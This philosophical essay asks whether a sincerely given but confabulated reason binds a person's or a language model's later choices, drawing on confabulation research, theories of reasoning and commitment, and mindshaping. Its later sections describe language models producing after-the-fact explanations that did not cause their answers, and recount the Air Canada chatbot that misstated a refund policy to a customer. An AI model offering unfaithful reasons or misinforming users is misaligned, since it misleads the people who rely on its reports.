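# Whether a stated reason binds later choices, in people and in language models

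## Stated reasons, confabulated reasons and what it means for a reason to bind

A stated reason is the consideration a speaker gives when asked why they chose or believe something. People's stated reasons are often wrong about what produced the choice, and those of language models can be wrong in the same way. Psychologists have long asked whether stated reasons are accurate. A less familiar question is whether a reason that did not produce a choice still constrains the speaker's next choice, and whether it can become a real reason for later ones.

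A manager is choosing between two finalists, A and B, for a post that involves a lot of writing. She picks A because she likes him. When a colleague asks why she chose him, she says "A writes better" and believes it, although she had not compared the candidates' writing before being asked. The next month a similar post opens, and one finalist is likeable but writes badly, while the other is dull but writes well. What effect, if any, does her earlier answer have on this second choice?

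In the second choice, she can either repeat the pattern of her earlier choice by taking the likeable candidate or keep to her earlier explanation by taking the good writer. In much ordinary hiring, the likeable candidate also looks like the better writer, so nobody can tell whether a choice is consistent with the person's earlier choices or with their stated reason.

### Confabulation and the stockings study

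The manager confabulates, which means sincerely giving a poorly grounded reason that usually did not produce the choice. A speaker with no good evidence about her own motives can still be right by luck, so Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, defines confabulation by its weak grounding rather than its falsehood. A related term, post hoc rationalization, means working out a reason after making a choice so that the choice appears justified. Unlike confabulation, it can be done knowingly, as a press officer does.

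Clinicians used the word "confabulation" for patients with damaged memories before social psychologists used it. Bortolotti describes Henry, who has frontal brain damage and says he has been married for four months, though he has been married for thirty years. When someone asks how he comes to have four children, he answers, also falsely, that they are adopted. The second answer makes the first consistent with having four children, so even here an ungrounded statement has some effect on what its speaker says next.

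The best-known evidence from people without brain damage is a small study that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet none mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all said no. A parallel study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a position effect. The researchers noticed the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence choices through the smell of the garments.

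Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, using theories from their culture, rather than by introspection. Texture is a plausible reason for liking stockings, while position on a table is not. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which the 1977 paper also reports, bears more closely on the manager. Subjects read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five things, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Subjects rated her on four qualities, then estimated how much each factor had affected each rating. Their estimates for intelligence closely matched the true effects, with a correlation of .94. The correlations were −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility, which amounts to no accuracy. Other people, who had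 not seen the file and heard only a one-line description of each factor, made nearly the same estimates, with similar accuracy.

If the manager resembles those subjects, "A writes better" is roughly what an outsider would have guessed about why managers hire people, so we learn little from it about her first choice. But it does reflect what people around her accept as a good reason for hiring, so it may have some influence on what she does later.

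Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The position of the stockings may also have been one cause among several, so a shopper who named something else could have been naming a more important cause. They also conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions turned out no better than their subjects' reports.

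Philosophers have raised a more basic objection, to the description of what the shoppers were doing. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who all say they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia sees the right-hand pair as brightest, perhaps because its position makes it stand out, and picks it for that reason, so her account of her choice is correct even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto picks by position without knowing it and comes up with the brightness when asked, so he confabulates. Swati also picks by position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice and gives a respectable reason without claiming that it was why she chose. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of the study but allows that the others may sometimes occur.

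Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, sides with Sylvia. He argues that the position of the stockings may explain why a shopper thought they were smoother, but she still acted on their supposed smoothness. If she invented anything, it was about the stockings, not her reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues along similar lines that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

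The manager could be like Sylvia. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a second experiment, in which subjects saw one of two staged interviews with the same college teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while the others found them irritating. Liking A could likewise have made his prose seem better to the manager. In that case "A writes better" was her reason from the start, even if mistaken, and there is no puzzle about how it could become her reason. The puzzle arises only if she is like Roberto, so the example stipulates that she chose A because she liked him and formed her opinion of his writing only when her colleague asked. We cannot tell from the stockings study how often real managers fit that description.

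### Motivating and justifying reasons

The word "reason" has several meanings here. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acts on. A justifying reason, which philosophers also call a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a justifying reason for it. If the minister is corrupt and introduces the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that benefit is her motivating reason, but it does not justify the tax. Other facts explain an act but neither favour it nor were in the agent's mind.

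The manager's liking for A is a fact of that last sort. She did not weigh it, and she would probably not offer it as grounds for hiring anyone. "A writes better" was not her motivating reason either, since she thought of it after choosing. If A does write better, that is still a justifying reason, and her choice is defensible even though she made it on other grounds.

At the second choice, the dull candidate's good writing is a justifying reason to hire him whatever the manager said last month, because the post involves writing. A manager who had given no reason last month could also hire him for his writing samples. So if our manager hires him, that doesn't prove that her earlier statement influenced her choice.

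### Two senses of binding

A stated reason can "bind" its speaker in two senses, which are often confused. It binds causally when stating it changes the probability of later choices. It binds normatively when stating it makes the speaker answerable, so that acting against it is a fault others may point out.

A stated reason binds causally if giving it changes the probability of a later choice. Let p₁ be the probability that the manager hires the good writer in the second round, given that she picked A and said "A writes better". Let p₀ be the probability that she would hire him if she had picked A and given no reason. Her reason binds her causally if p₁ differs from p₀, and it makes her more likely to hire the good writer if p₁ is larger. Suppose 60 of every 100 managers in her position would hire the good writer without having given a reason. If 60 of every 100 who gave the reason also hire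 him, all 60 appear to have acted on it, but giving it had no effect.

We can test whether the content of the reason matters by having the manager pick A but say "A has more experience". If she is then just as likely to hire the good writer next month as when she cited A's writing, giving a reason may have had an effect, but the mention of writing did not.

Normative binding does not depend on any of these numbers. If the manager forgets her remark and hires the likeable poor writer, as she would have done had she never made it, then p₁ equals p₀ and her remark has not bound her causally. Her colleague can still fairly object that last month she chose on the basis of writing. She owes an answer: that this post is different, that she has changed her mind about writing, or that she was wrong about why she picked A.

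Conversely, words can change a person's later choice without making her answerable for anything. Suppose the manager never gave her colleague a reason, but read "A writes better" aloud from a sample script at a training session on interviews. Nobody would take the line as her opinion, and nobody could reproach her for departing from it. But the phrase may still have made her think about writing, and next month she may read the samples more carefully and hire the good writer.

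Bortolotti acknowledges that the stockings study does not show whether confabulated reasons bind later choices causally. Nobody knows, she writes, whether people who said they had chosen a pair for its texture would pick the softest pair in the next survey. *Confabulation*, an essay on The Brains Blog, makes a more confident claim about a hiring case much like the manager's. It argues that giving the reason fits a puzzling choice into a wider set of values, and that those values "guide my future actions". This is a causal claim, but the essay offers no experiment to support it. Some evidence comes from choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice and often defend the option they rejected. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) suggests that defending that option may make people more likely to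 stick to it.

### Consistency without commitment

A speaker's later choices can match an earlier statement even if she did not commit herself to anything by making it. Two long-standing ideas in social psychology explain how this happens.

In 1957 Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their acts and attitudes are inconsistent, and reduce it by changing an attitude. Nisbett and Wilson describe a dissonance experiment in which Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to sit through a second round of painful electric shocks. Some were told that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was more or less idly curious. The second group learned faster in the second round and showed weaker skin responses to the shocks, as if they had decided that the shocks were not so bad, but they did not report significantly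 less pain. The manager may feel a similar discomfort if she suspects that she had no good ground for picking A, and she may ease it by coming to believe that writing matters a great deal. That belief could then influence the second choice, even though she has made no promise. She could also ease the discomfort by deciding that charm is a qualification, which would have the opposite effect on the second choice.

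Self-perception is inferring one's own attitudes from one's own behaviour, as an observer would. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed the idea in the 1960s, and self-perception requires no discomfort. Gantman, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017), in a review of how people explain actions whose causes they cannot see, cite an experiment in which each participant sat with two bowls of crackers and a confederate of the researchers who ate only one kind. Participants tended to eat more of that kind themselves. Asked afterwards, they reported preferring the cracker they had eaten more of, and they were unaware of having copied anyone. In the same way, the manager may hear herself praise A's writing and conclude that she is someone who hires people for their writing.

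### How a language model writes, and where its words persist

Applying these findings about people to language models requires separate evidence, because a model produces its explanations differently. A language model is a very large set of numbers, which its developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. When someone uses it, the model takes in the text so far, called the context, and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software then picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The context includes both the user's words and everything the model has already written in that conversation.

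If a user pastes in two job applications and asks a language model which candidate to hire, the model may give "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.4, then sample "A". If the user asks why, the model continues a text that already recommends A, and "A writes better" is a likely continuation. Had it sampled "B", it would probably have praised B instead. A reason written after the choice cannot have produced it, although the quality of the candidates' writing may have influenced the choice. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, but coming first does not by itself make it a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what in fact produced the answer.

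When a language model gives a reason for a choice, such as "A writes better", that sentence stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, and the model generates each new word from text that includes it. How strongly the sentence affects later choices, and in which direction, has to be tested by experiment. A new conversation normally starts without it, and the model then has no more access to its earlier explanation than a stranger would.

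Many products also keep notes from one conversation and insert them into the context of a later one. The sentence can return through these notes, in whatever form they preserve it. A note might record only the choice ("user's firm hired A") or only the reason ("prefers strong writers").

The third place is the model itself. Ordinary use doesn't change its numbers, but a developer may collect conversations and use them for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. If those examples include recommendations that praise good writing, the model may come to favour good writers even in conversations where nobody has mentioned the earlier case and there is no stated reason to quote back to it.

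Causal binding is easier to measure in a model than in a person. A researcher can run the second choice many times with "A writes better" in the context and many times with only that sentence deleted, which gives estimates of p₁ and p₀ for the same model. A manager who has given a reason can't be returned to the state she was in before she gave it, so psychologists have to compare groups of people who did and did not give a reason.

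### Three views and the questions that divide them

There are three competing views of the manager's sentence. On the first, her stated reason is a public commitment. By giving it, she has let her colleagues hold her to it, whatever went on in her head when she picked A. On the second, stating the reason shapes her, and she gradually becomes a person who hires for writing because she and others describe her as one. Philosophers call this mindshaping, which means using talk about minds to make people fit what is said of them, rather than to describe them. On the third, the sentence is only a story about a past choice, and if her later conduct matches it, other causes are enough to explain the match.

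The views differ most clearly on whether stating the reason changes later choices at all. If it never does, the shaping view fails. Someone who thinks of reasons as commitments can accept that result, since people break commitments and remain answerable for them, while a deflationist expects p₁ and p₀ to be close. If there is an effect, the next question is whether the content of the reason matters, so that saying "A writes better" leads her to choose good writers in particular, or whether giving any explanation would have made her more loyal to her earlier choice.

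The manager seems answerable for the reason she gave, although it is less obvious how far it obliges her, since it was false about her when she said it. With a language model, those who might be answerable include the model, the company that trained it and the person who acted on its advice.

The hardest question is when a stated reason becomes a real one. Suppose the manager hires the dull candidate next month and again says that he writes better. This time, that may be her real reason. This is more likely if she read the writing samples before deciding and would have chosen the other finalist if the samples had been swapped.

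## The view that giving a reason is a public commitment

On the commitment view, the manager's colleagues can hold her to the reason she gave, whatever made her pick A. The view draws support from a psychological theory of why people give reasons and from philosophers' accounts of what a speaker commits to by making a claim.

### Arguing and justifying

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argued that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments. They define a trait's function as an effect that explains why the trait evolved and lasted. People both walk and run, for example, but the human foot suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is its main function. Mercier and Sperber doubted most psychologists' assumption that reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions, partly because people who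 reason about their intuitive conclusions tend to rationalize them rather than correct them.

Their alternative starts from a problem with communication. Listeners gain from what others tell them, but speakers may mislead them, so listeners weigh how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and check whether the message fits what they already believe. This caution also leads them to reject some true and useful messages. An argument helps because the speaker can start from premises the listener already accepts and show that it would be incoherent to accept them and reject the conclusion. The listener can then judge the argument without trusting the speaker.

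There is a fair amount of evidence for this part of the theory. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) cite dozens of experiments in which groups worked on problems with a demonstrably correct answer. When the members cooperated, one person with the answer could nearly always convince the rest. They also cite an experiment in which people rated equally strong arguments attributed to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect the ratings.

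Mercier and Sperber added a second function, justification, in their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*. *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019) attributes this function to how much humans cooperate with people outside their families. To choose partners, people need to know who is competent and fair. They see only a little of how others behave, and can interpret it in several ways, so they also rely heavily on testimony and gossip. This gives everyone a motive to protect their reputation by explaining what they did, and gives observers a motive to check the explanations. Because of this second function, Mercier and Sperber now call their theory "interactionist" rather than "argumentative".

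The two functions differ in what the listener is supposed to do with the reason. Sperber (2017), in *The Function of Reason*, explains that people who justify themselves want to show that they "can be trusted to have similarly good reasons in the future", not to get others to think or act as they did.

If the manager says "A writes better" before the appointment, to win over a colleague who prefers B, she is arguing. The colleague can read both candidates' samples, so it doesn't matter whether her real motive is that she likes A. If she says it afterwards, when the colleague asks why she chose A, she is justifying herself, and the colleague is judging her as well as A. A false account of her motives seems to matter much more here, which makes it harder to see how it could commit her to anything.

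### How a justification commits someone who did not act on it

Mercier and Sperber describe the causal role that people give to reasons as largely fictitious. They say people choose the reasons they attribute to themselves more for their value as justifications than for their psychological accuracy. The same passage of their book, reproduced in Dogramaci's *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), describes the ability to give reasons as a tool "for expressing commitments, and for creating mutual expectations". Stone's review of the book, *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, quotes a similar line, in which giving reasons is primarily "a way to establish reputations and coordinate expectations".

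These passages do not explain how an inaccurate justification could create a commitment, but we can work it out from the manager's case. Her colleague has seen her make one choice, which is consistent with a preference for good writers, charming people or experienced ones. When she says "A writes better", she singles out the first. In effect, she says that she judges candidates by their writing and that this is the right way to judge them for this post.

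The colleague can now use the manager's reason to make plans. He might encourage a shy friend who writes well to apply next month, or ask the next applicants for longer writing samples. The manager gains some credit for hiring on merit, which she keeps only if her later conduct doesn't make her look dishonest or arbitrary. If she hires the likeable applicant who writes poorly next month, the colleague will probably notice, because he was expecting something else. He can ask her why, and if she has no good answer, she loses some of her credit with him and with anyone he tells.

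These steps depend on what she said, who heard it and what they did about it, not on what caused her to pick A. The process can therefore break down if, for example, the colleague forgets the remark or a different panel handles the next post.

Even when everyone remembers, the commitment is quite weak. At most, the manager has committed herself to counting good writing in a candidate's favour for posts like this one, and to having an explanation when something else outweighs it. If the better writer had missed every deadline in his last job, she could turn him down without going back on that commitment.

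The manager's remark may also influence her before anyone complains. According to the *Précis*, people who reason alone without a strong intuition drift towards whichever option is easiest to justify. If she is torn between the two finalists next month, the good writer will be easier to defend because the manager has already told someone that writing matters. This would be causal binding. Psychologists have tested for something like it by telling people in advance that they will have to account for their choices.

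### What a speaker takes on by making a claim

The reputational story explains why the manager may be worse off if she departs from her reason, but not why her colleague would be right to object. The philosopher Robert Brandom offers an account of this in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares conversation to a game in which each participant keeps score of everyone's commitments, including their own, and of which commitments each person is entitled to. A speaker who asserts something licenses others to repeat the claim on her authority and takes on a duty to defend it if challenged. She also commits herself to whatever follows from the claim, even if she hasn't thought of it, so the colleague may recognize commitments that the manager hasn't noticed.

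This helps with the manager, who claimed that A is the better writer, that good writing counts in a candidate's favour for this post, and that his writing was why she picked him. The claim about her motive is false, but the claim that good writing counts may well be true whatever her motive was, and it is the one that applies to next month's choice.

If she finds out that she picked A for his charm, she should withdraw the claim about her motive. She can keep the claim about writing ("I did like him, but writing really does matter in this job"), and as long as she does, her colleague can hold her to it. Bortolotti's shopper Swati meant only to justify her choice, so she would have no claim about her motive to withdraw.

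A commitment made in ignorance of one's own motives stands until it is withdrawn. The manager was mistaken about why she had chosen A, but she understood what she was saying about writing. If she no longer thinks that writing matters, she is free to say so, and her colleague can then reasonably ask what changed her mind. One could object that such a commitment should not count, much as a court may set aside a contract that someone signed under a serious mistake. The objection has some force, since the manager might never have mentioned writing had she known that she chose A for his charm, and her mistake does give her a good excuse for withdrawing the commitment.

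Bart Geurts, a philosopher of language, puts more weight on action. In *Communication as Commitment Sharing* (2019) he argues that people communicate mainly to negotiate commitments, rather than to convey beliefs and intentions. He analyses a commitment as a relation between a speaker, a hearer and a proposition, in which the speaker is committed to the hearer to act on the proposition. The purpose of these commitments is to let people coordinate their actions.

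Geurts's version fits the hiring case well, because the colleague cares about how the manager will act. It also clarifies who may complain. The colleague heard her reason, so she owes him consistency or an explanation. An applicant who never heard it may have other grounds for complaint, such as a job advertisement that asked for good writing, but he can't accuse her of breaking her word to him.

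Her statement adds something even though good writing was already a justifying reason. She can no longer tell this colleague that it never occurred to her that writing mattered, and he now has a complaint about her in particular as well as about the quality of the decision. Neither Brandom's scorekeeping nor Geurts's relation settles by itself whether the commitment also gives her a new justifying reason to prefer good writers.

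### Why people answer when they do not know

The manager could have avoided this by saying "I don't know, I just preferred him." People rarely say that, and what their answers commit them to depends partly on why they don't.

In *Confabulating Reasons* (2020), Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini considers cases in which people can't tell by introspection what caused their attitudes. She argues that the reasons they give are mostly arguments to justify those attitudes, rather than failed attempts to identify causes or read their own minds. If Ganapini is right, the manager's answer was mainly about the merits of hiring A, and the discovery that she chose him for his charm refutes only a minor part of what she meant.

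Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, gives the manager's motive a larger role. She argues that people have a rational obligation to explain their own attitudes by citing their motivating reasons, and to know that the explanation is correct. For example, someone who believes it will rain tomorrow because of the forecast ought to cite the forecast, even if it is also true that she believes it because she trusts authority figures. According to Keeling, people want to have met this obligation, and this desire leads them to produce a plausible reason when they had no motivating reason or can't find it. On this account, the manager tried to state her motivating reason and failed.

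Keeling supports her account with three patterns. First, confabulators tend to cite considerations in favour of their view rather than causes such as their upbringing. In her example, experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to an ethics questionnaire, then asked them to explain a position they had never taken. The participants offered moral arguments for it and did not say that their parents had taught them to believe it.

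The second pattern is that people confabulate even without an audience. In studies published in 1989, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to write down the reasons for their attitudes and told them that nobody would ever read the answers. The participants still gave mistaken reasons. This counts against the simple explanation that people make up reasons to avoid embarrassment.

The third pattern is that people cite motivating reasons more readily for themselves than for others. In one study, people described a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained both sides' behaviour. Strangers then explained the same behaviour from that description. The people in the conflict gave more motivating reasons, and the strangers gave more plain causes. Keeling admits that this study is about actions and that nobody has directly tested whether the pattern holds for false explanations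 of attitudes.

The answers that nobody would read are also a difficulty for the commitment view. People who write them make no public commitment, so the wish to make one can't be the only source of confabulated reasons. Mercier and Sperber can reply that solitary reasoning is a by-product of a social ability, and that people often rehearse reasons in case they later have to defend themselves. This reply is plausible, but its flexibility makes it hard to test.

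The commitment view is about what happens once someone else hears the reason, so it does not depend on settling the matter. If the manager writes "A writes better" in a private diary, her colleague cannot hold her to it. She might still feel bound by what she wrote, but that would be a commitment to herself.

### How well the theory stands up

Dogramaci raises the most direct objection to the idea that justification has an evolutionary function. He finds three suggested benefits in Mercier and Sperber's book: giving reasons lets others know what to expect, helps people decide whom to trust, and helps them coordinate. He then asks what benefit could come from advertising reasons that are usually not the motives people acted on. If the manager invented her reason, it is unclear why hearing it should make her colleague trust her more. He also thinks that saying people justify themselves to manage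 their reputation is like saying we sleep in order to rest. An explanation of why humans evolved to eat has to mention nutrition, not just hunger. He says he can't work out what Mercier and Sperber are proposing, not that their theory is false.

Mercier and Sperber's *Replies to Critics* appeared the year before Dogramaci's paper, so it does not answer him, but their other work suggests an answer in outline. Sperber argues that the ability to persuade others could not have evolved just to manipulate them, because listeners would have evolved defences against it. A similar argument should apply to justifications. If they were no guide to what speakers would do later, people would eventually stop listening to them, and speakers would gain nothing by offering them.

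Justifications can work as the theory requires only if a stated reason helps listeners predict what the speaker will do. Suppose again that 60 in 100 managers who gave no reason would hire the good writer. If 75 in 100 managers who cited writing hire him, the colleague is right to pay attention to the remark, even if none of those managers originally chose on the basis of writing.

A higher number could have two explanations. Giving the reason may change the managers, perhaps because they don't want to look inconsistent. Or the managers who cite writing may have cared about it all along, in which case the remark is evidence of what they value but doesn't affect their later choices. Nisbett and Bellows's hiring experiment gives some reason to doubt the second explanation, since its subjects explained their judgments much as outsiders did.

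If stating a reason neither causes speakers to act on it later nor reveals what the speakers are like, Dogramaci's objection succeeds, except that hearers may still get a smaller benefit. He reads the theory as saying that people use reasons to advertise, truly or falsely, that they follow the accepted norms. The colleague would then learn only that the manager knows which reasons are respectable in their firm. That is worth knowing about a new employee, but it seems a small benefit for an ability as elaborate as giving reasons.

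Mercier and Sperber's own findings point to another weakness in this view. They hold that when people produce reasons, they look for ones that support their own side and don't demand much of them. If so, the manager can easily find an excuse next month for hiring the likeable candidate. She can say that this post involves more contact with clients, and believe it. Her first reason binds her only if her colleague rejects poor excuses.

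Mercier and Sperber think that people are much more demanding when they judge other people's reasons. But the *Précis* limits this claim to reasons meant to change the listener's mind, and the group experiments are about arguments of that kind. A colleague who hears a justification usually hasn't been asked to change his mind, and he may want to stay on good terms with the manager. The *Replies* acknowledge that an employee may say he agrees with a boss's bad reason while privately thinking it poor. There is much less evidence for the justificatory function than for the argumentative one, and Dogramaci notes that the book's section on the justificatory function is only three and a half pages long.

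Other critics accept more of the theory. In *Why reason?* (2018), the philosopher Kim Sterelny has some minor complaints but considers the evolutionary case well made. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, agrees with Mercier and Sperber on some points but questions whether reason is a mental module, meaning a specialized mechanism with its own job. She also questions whether the bias towards one's own side is an adaptation, and whether reason must have evolved because it benefited individuals rather than groups. She instead looks at how social and cultural surroundings may shape the way people produce and evaluate arguments. Mercier and Sperber have responded that the usual objections to modules apply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's influential conception of them, but not to their own looser one.

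Much of this dispute makes little difference to the manager. If Dutilh Novaes is right that the practice depends mostly on culture, people may hold one another to stated reasons strictly in some firms and hardly at all in others. The manager would still owe her colleague an explanation in a firm where people expect one.

Prochownik (2019) raises a different challenge in *Three Questions About the Social Function of Reason*, asking whether reasons have other social functions, such as showing who shares a group's views. Mercier and Sperber agree that people use reasons this way, but they don't count this use as part of the function of reason because a religious or political badge does the same job. It may still affect what a reason commits someone to. If the manager's colleagues take "A writes better" mainly as a sign that she sides with those who care about standards, they may forgive her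 for hiring one poor writer but not for mocking the firm's writing test.

### Who is answerable when a language model gives a reason

Suppose the manager pastes two applications into a chatbot that runs on a language model, and it recommends A because "A writes better". The following month, in a new conversation about a similar post, it recommends the likeable candidate who writes badly. It is not obvious that the second recommendation breaks a commitment, since Mercier and Sperber's theory is about people who have reputations to protect and does not automatically apply to software.

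Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can make an assertion. In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that it can't. He holds that using language is, apart from some niche cases, a way of acting, and that acting requires intentions. He thinks only autonomous organisms have intentions, and that current models are mechanisms whose purposes come from outside them, though they have taken a first step towards becoming agents. If his argument succeeds, a chatbot's stated reason doesn't commit it to anything, because stating the reason wasn't an act.

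An important question is whether commitments require intentions. Geurts treats commitments as relations between parties and does not define them by what goes on in the speaker's mind. Companies, which are not organisms, also make commitments. But their human officers form intentions on their behalf, so Gubelmann could say that the example supports him.

In *AI Assertion* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement follows from their view of assertion as a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second.

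The requirement about sanctions closely matches the part of the manager's story in which she risks her reputation. When a user complains that the chatbot has contradicted itself, it will often apologize, but it loses nothing by doing so. The user may stop using the product, which hurts the company that sells it. A bad rating is arguably a sanction, since developers may use ratings in later training, but the rating then changes the model through the developer's decision, and it is doubtful that this amounts to holding the model responsible.

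There are also reasons to treat a chatbot's answers as assertions. Users rely on them as they would on a person's, and developers train the models to be relied on in this way. A user can challenge an answer and get a defence of it, or point out that two answers conflict and get a correction. This means that a user can at least keep score on a chatbot, in Brandom's sense.

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), find weighty considerations on both sides of the question of whether chatbots assert things. They reject two compromises, one treating the chatbot as a proxy that asserts things on someone else's behalf and the other treating its assertions as a useful fiction. Drawing on how children come to assert things, they propose a category of "proto-assertion" for speakers who are only partway there, and they place chatbots in it. This seems a reasonable description of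 the chatbot's answers, but it leaves open how much a proto-assertion commits anyone to.

A chatbot's stated reason might bind the conversation, the model or the company, so it helps to consider each separately. Within a single conversation, "A writes better" stays in the context, so the user and the chatbot share a record of it. If the chatbot goes on to praise a poor writer for the same post, the user can quote the earlier sentence and ask for an explanation, much as the manager's colleague does. But a conversation has no reputation to lose, and once it ends, nothing remains for anyone to hold to account.

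The model lasts longer than a single conversation, but it may be running thousands of them at once. Given identical applications, it may recommend applicant A for his writing in one conversation and applicant B for his experience in another, because the software picks its words partly at random. If each reason were the model's commitment, the model would constantly break its commitments, and we would have no good way to choose which reason to hold it to. If a developer published a general statement that its model judges job applications on merit, that would be a firmer commitment, but it would be the developer's.

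A company has a continuing identity, money and a reputation, and courts can make it pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia, the tribunal held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, set out on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused to pay it.

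Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. This means causing someone loss through a careless and misleading statement on which they reasonably relied.

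The decision is minor and does not settle the philosophical debate. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything, and Air Canada had not explained what sort of software the chatbot was. Air Canada's chatbot had also described a policy, whereas the manager's chatbot gave a reason for a recommendation. It is unclear whether a company would be liable if its chatbot cited good writing as its reason one month and ignored it the next, since the manager might find it hard to show that she had relied on the first answer and lost money as a result.

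The manager may be answerable as well. If she tells B that he lost because A writes better, she has given that reason herself, and B can hold her to it. Saying that the reason came from a chatbot would be a poor excuse, just as blaming a consultant would be if she had copied it from the consultant's report without reading the samples.

A person who gives a reason is normally answerable for it and also makes the next choice, so a complaint can influence that choice directly. When a chatbot gives a reason, the company or the manager answers for it, but the model generates the next recommendation. In a new conversation, the model will usually have no record of the complaint. Air Canada could correct its chatbot after losing the case, but unless someone at the airline did so, the next bereaved customer might well have received the same wrong answer.

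## The view that stated reasons shape the person who states them

According to the shaping view, people partly become what they say they are, so a reason that was false of the manager when she gave it could be true of her a year later. Even a reason she writes only in her private diary may change her. She may read next month's samples more carefully, or begin to think of herself as someone who cares about prose.

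### Mindreading and mindshaping

Philosophers call everyday talk about beliefs, wishes and motives "folk psychology". Most have assumed that people use it mainly for mindreading, which means working out what is going on in someone's head in order to explain or predict what they do. On this view, "Sarah took the exit because she wanted to avoid the traffic jam" is a good remark when Sarah had that wish and it made her take the exit.

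Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki are among the philosophers who think that people often talk about what someone thinks or wants in order to shape that person's mind, not just to describe it. When a father says to his small daughter "you want to share those with your brother, don't you?", he is probably telling her what a kind sister would want, in the hope that she will come to want it, rather than reporting a wish he has detected. This is called mindshaping, and it also happens when people imitate one another, enforce norms and tell stories about the groups they belong to. Defenders of this view accept that people also work out what others think and want, but they think this is feasible largely because shaping has already made people's behaviour easier to understand.

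A mindshaping remark succeeds if the person comes to fit it. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, cites two studies of children that fit this idea. In one, telling children they were tidy made them tidier than stressing the importance of tidiness did. In the other, children whom adults had called generous were more likely to behave generously later. But in both studies adults supplied the description, and it was flattering, so the studies don't show that a reason people make up for themselves has the same effect.

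### Living up to a reason one has made up

People normally treat a speaker as the authority on her own mind. Philosophers call this first-person authority. If a manager says she values good writing, her colleague will usually take her word for it, but he would want evidence if she said the same about someone else. Confabulation seems to undermine this authority, because a speaker who invents her reasons is no better informed about them than anyone else.

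Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) argue in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* that this worry depends on treating what people say about themselves purely as mindreading. If describing oneself is also a way of shaping oneself, then whether the description succeeds depends partly on what the speaker does afterwards.

Strijbos and de Bruin consider two accounts of how stating reasons could shape the person who states them. The first comes from the philosopher Richard Moran, who holds that someone asked whether she believes a claim should consider whether the claim is true. She makes up her mind by weighing reasons, and she has authority over the result because the decision is hers. Strijbos and de Bruin object that the influences in confabulation studies, such as the position of a pair of stockings, affect people's deliberation without their noticing, and that deliberating again wouldn't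 remove them. Deliberation also doesn't reliably change habits. In one of their examples, a parent sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. The parent's spouse raises the matter, the parent reasons it through again and reaches the same conclusion, and eventually the spouse stops listening.

Strijbos and de Bruin prefer McGeer's account, in which people earn authority by regulating themselves to live up to what they have said. To do this, a parent could leave the office laptop at work or ask a colleague to send them home at five. Moran regards such techniques as manipulating oneself from outside. Strijbos and de Bruin reply that taking a drug to change one's mood differs from ringing a friend for support, and that someone with good reasons for using such a technique is still acting responsibly.

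After saying that writing matters, the manager could similarly arrange to read the next applicants' samples, with the names removed, before she meets them, so that a charming finalist couldn't influence her view of his prose. This would be self-commitment, in which a person binds her later choices by stating her reasons now, and it would work even if she felt no particular enthusiasm for good writing next month.

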